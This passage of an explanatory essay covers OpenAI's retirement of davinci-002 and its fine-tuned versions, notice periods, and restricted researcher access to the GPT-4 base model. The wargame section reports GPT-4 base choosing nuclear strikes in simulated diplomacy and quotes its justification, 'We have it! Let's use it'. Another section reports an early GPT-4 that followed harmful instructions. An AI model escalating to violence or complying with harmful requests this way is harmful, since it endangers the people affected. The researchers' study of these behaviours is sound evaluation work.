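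The shutdown seems to have happened on time. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), published on October 7, reported that OpenAI had shut down both models on September 28, and endoflife.date gives the same date. Both sites rely on OpenAI's schedule, so their reports are not fully independent. By November, OpenAI had also removed the models from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

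Fine-tuned versions lasted slightly longer. When OpenAI ended new fine-tuning in 2024, it said that existing fine-tuned models were "not affected by this deprecation". In April 2026 it told developers by email that those models would stop working on October 23. The earlier statement concerned only the end of training, so OpenAI had not broken a promise, but Digital Matters warned that similar wording was still on the *Deprecations* page and could mislead people. One developer on the forum objected to losing fine-tuned models that many users had spent a lot of time adjusting, and another planned to switch to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models.

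This shutdown probably went ahead too, though the evidence is weaker. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the fine-tuned versions, and endoflife.date does not track them. If OpenAI kept to both dates, then for 25 days researchers could run a fine-tuned davinci-002 but not the unmodified model needed as a control.

### How much notice OpenAI gave

| What OpenAI ended | Notice | End date | Days |
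|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to code-davinci-002 | March 20, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | 3 |
| The original GPT-3 base models | July 6, 2023 | January 4, 2024 | 182 |
| New fine-tuning on davinci-002 and babbage-002 | August 29, 2024 | October 28, 2024 | 60 |
| davinci-002 and babbage-002 | September 26, 2025 | September 28, 2026 | 367 |
| Fine-tuned versions of those two | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 |

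OpenAI never again gave users of a base model as little warning as in March 2023. Its notice for the original GPT-3 models would have been two days short of the six-month minimum in its 2026 policy, and users of davinci-002 got a year, twice the minimum. A year was unusually long for OpenAI. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how open-source projects handle retirements, lists 181 days' notice for gpt-4-turbo-preview, 182 for o1-mini and 183 for gpt-4-vision-preview. Users of the Assistants API, an interface that developers had built products on, got 365.

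The policy is not a guarantee, and it allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire its remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice. These appear to be generally available models, and OpenAI gave no such reason for the shorter period in its list. In a topic on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI can also change the policy. Between August and November 2026, it added image generation models to the category that gets only three months' notice, and on November 10 it gave exactly three months' notice for gpt-image-2.

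Longer notice helps researchers with work in progress. Nguyen and colleagues, whose study was under way when the Codex email arrived, could have finished it comfortably with a year's notice. It helps less when someone wants to check a paper long after publication. The biomedical papers examined in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* were published an average of 546 days, or about 18 months, before the retirement of a model they mentioned. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. They have to arrange this with its sales team, which is unlikely to be practical for someone who only wants to rerun one experiment.

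## Access to the GPT-4 base model and what followed (2023 to 2026)

On March 22, 2023, while OpenAI was partly reversing the Codex shutdown, Sam Altman offered researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, but customers could use only the post-trained version. Researchers could not use the GPT-4 base model to check results from code-davinci-002, but it was potentially much better for new research because it was the base of the strongest model OpenAI sold.

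### Who got access

Altman made the offer in a tweet. OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients or the terms they accepted. By late 2023, people interested in the model described access as very selective.

The researcher janus was one of those who got access to the GPT-4 base model. In late 2023 janus posted some impressions of it, but said they were still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs.

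Other people did publish outputs. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues quoted the model's outputs in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) and released their simulation data. Simon Rich, a humor writer who had worked on a book of poems generated by code-davinci-002, published text from a newer model that he called "base4". A friend at OpenAI had been sending him its jokes. Either OpenAI gave some people permission to publish sooner than others, or it set different terms for different people.

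The people who tested GPT-4 before its release are a separate group, and many of them probably never used the base model. OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behavior. The report's samples from "early GPT-4" include a refusal to help find cheap cigarettes that begins "As an AI model developed by OpenAI", which is how an assistant writes. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for two months in 2022, described an early version that OpenAI had trained with heavy RLHF to be "purely helpful". It followed instructions, including harmful ones.

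Rachel Freedman, an AI safety researcher, recalled another pre-release program in a forum comment collected in *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*. Freedman thought it had only five to ten researchers, who had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the program existed. OpenAI later released them from the agreement. It is unclear which version of GPT-4 they used, and Freedman acknowledged that she had no proof of the program beyond her word.

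### OpenAI's comparison of the two versions

The best evidence about what post-training did to GPT-4 comes from OpenAI, which had both versions. On the multiple-choice sections of the exams OpenAI used, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from its original training. Post-training did help on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with false but popular answers. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, while the RLHF model did much better.

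Post-training made calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and used log probabilities to measure the model's confidence in each of the choices A to D. It then sorted the choices into bins by confidence. The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error,

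Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of choices in bin b and N is the total. The error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to more than seven.

The training objectives may explain this. If the true frequency of each possible next token is qᵢ and the model assigns it probability pᵢ, the expected loss in base training is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is smallest when the model matches the true frequencies (pᵢ = qᵢ). RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, and a model can earn that reward by putting nearly all its probability on one good answer. This could also contribute to mode collapse, although OpenAI did not test that here.

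Outsiders could not repeat the comparison. They could not test the public model this way until the Chat Completions API returned log probabilities, and testing the base model still required OpenAI's approval.

The same problem affects GPT-4's scores on the standard academic benchmarks, because OpenAI ran those tests on the base model. Customers could not use the model that scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K. Code-davinci-002 scored 60.1% on GSM8K, but that comparison also favors GPT-4 because OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data.

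### The wargame study

Rivera and colleagues gave the base model a very different test. They wanted to know whether language models would escalate conflicts if governments let them make military and diplomatic decisions, and they compared GPT-4 base with four post-trained models. Each simulation worked as follows:

1. Eight agents, all running on the same language model, each controlled a fictional nation with its own history and goals.
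2. On each of 14 turns, every agent wrote out some private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes. The instructions allowed up to three actions a turn, plus any number of messages.
3. GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences, and the agents saw the summary on the next turn.
4. The researchers put every action into one of six categories, from de-escalation (x = 1) to nuclear escalation (x = 6), and scored it 2ˣ − 4. A peaceful gesture counted −2 and a nuclear strike 60.

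Each model ran ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one beginning after an invasion and one beginning after a cyberattack.

| Model | Nuclear share of actions, neutral | After an invasion | After a cyberattack | Average escalation score, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% | 19.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 20.87 |
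| Claude 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% | 4.44 |

In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 base took about 20 nuclear actions per simulation, and GPT-4 took none. To justify one attack, the base model wrote that many countries have nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 still had a slightly higher escalation score than the base model because the score adds up all actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many.

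The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is large, but it is weak evidence that the base model was aggressive in any consistent way. The base model's shares of nuclear, violent and non-violent escalation barely changed when the simulation opened with an invasion. If it had picked uniformly from the list of actions, each action would have made up 3.7% of its choices, so a nuclear share of 7% is not far from what careless choice could produce. Its choices were not purely random, since it sent about three messages for every nuclear strike. But these numbers fit a model that often continued the text with some action from the list, without much regard to the situation.

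The comparison also cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of training to follow instructions, because GPT-4 had both and the base model had neither. An instruction-following version without safety training, like the one Labenz described, would have been a useful third model to compare. The base model had a shorter context window, so Rivera and colleagues left the history of past actions out of its prompts. They tested several changes to the prompts and found no significant effect on their results.

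The researchers expected GPT-4 base to answer less precisely and with less care for safety. They were careful to report its results separately and to say that it did not represent the models that companies deploy. They described the whole study as a proof of concept. They argued that the base model's behavior still mattered because other researchers had found safety training easy to undo, so someone could turn a safe model into something like its base version. That argument is incomplete, because a model that has lost its refusals will usually still follow instructions, which GPT-4 base did not reliably do.

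Anyone can reanalyze the study's published data with the released code, but rerunning the base-model experiments requires OpenAI's permission. Without it, outsiders cannot try the obvious next experiment, which is to replace the instructions with a few worked examples of sensible turns and see whether the nuclear strikes disappear.

### What janus reported

janus's account is qualitative. The method was to generate four continuations of about 100 tokens, pick one, and repeat. janus found GPT-4 base far more intelligent than code-davinci-002, and thought the improvement was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. On technical subjects it made fewer conceptual errors. It was also good at inferring who had written a prompt, though it usually guessed that the year was 2020 or 2021.

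GPT-4 base was harder to steer than earlier base models. If a prompt contained an inconsistency, code-davinci-002 tended to work it into a surreal story, while GPT-4 base might write a complaint about the gibberish and end the text. Prompts written by a post-trained model could also make its output repetitive.

These observations come from someone with unusual experience of base models and suggest experiments, but they are not measurements. janus chose which continuations to keep, had worked with the model in depth only twice, and could not yet show readers the outputs.

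### Arguments over wider access

OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it restricted GPT-4 base. The closest it came was citing competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's size, training data and methods. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, gave similar reasons for closed releases across the industry and warned that such releases made outside safety research harder.

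The safety concern is that a base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had sold access to base models to anyone for years, but GPT-4 was much more capable. Supporters of access reply that a company can let researchers query a model without giving them its weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists base models among the things outside scrutineers need, and recommends this kind of "structured access" because a leaked model cannot be recalled. Withholding GPT-4 base also prevents much less misuse now than it did in 2023, because anyone has been able to download the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 since 2024.

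Commercial secrecy is harder to dismiss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that log probabilities can reveal a model's architecture. A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector of h numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The resulting score vectors span only about h dimensions, so someone who collects enough of them can work out h, the model's width. But this also applies to post-trained models, and a company can limit how many probabilities it returns.

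Charnock and colleagues also propose confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each researcher does. These protect the company, but a confidentiality agreement can stop researchers from publishing the evidence for their claims.

Providing access also takes staff time and computing capacity. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a single contact person, and argue that the benefits may outweigh the burden because companies already arrange outside evaluations voluntarily. That shows that companies find the current level of access worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that they would gain from keeping an old base model running for a few academics.

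Even generous access leaves the company in control. Anderljung and colleagues note that whoever grants access has "de-facto veto power" over the research. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which draws on twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. They count provider credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, and argue that evaluators need a say over publication and continuity. With GPT-4 base, janus had to wait for permission to publish, and OpenAI made no public commitment about how long the model would remain available.

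### What OpenAI offers in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether anyone can still use GPT-4 base, and it has not publicly offered the base version of any later flagship model. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Researchers can keep copies of these models, so they would not lose access through a sudden retirement, and they can read the log probabilities and inspect the internals. But both are post-trained reasoning models, and OpenAI did not publish their base versions.

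The Researcher Access Program now gives only credits for public models. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a research organization or a nonprofit that does research. Recipients cannot extend the credits or take them to a new employer. Safety researchers must still follow the normal usage policies, and must appeal if OpenAI suspends their accounts by mistake.

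On its application portal, OpenAI invites proposals on how models work "mechanistically" and on how to extract knowledge from them. API credits are a poor fit for this research because the API does not expose a model's internal activations.

The terms of OpenAI's program are fairly clear compared with those of similar programs. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) compared ten such programs in September 2026, using two separate AI-assisted readings of their public documents. Six did not state how long access lasted, but OpenAI's did. OpenAI did not state who was liable for how researchers used the access, or report any measure of what the program had achieved.

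Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes OpenAI's largest academic offer, a plan to give 100,000 researchers free access to its most advanced models through 2027 and let each invite four collaborators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to faculty and postdoctoral researchers with recent publications in the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering or computer science. The eligible fields do not include linguistics or psychology, whose researchers have used base models to study language and compare machines with people. The program provides ChatGPT, a post-trained product that does not give its users log probabilities.
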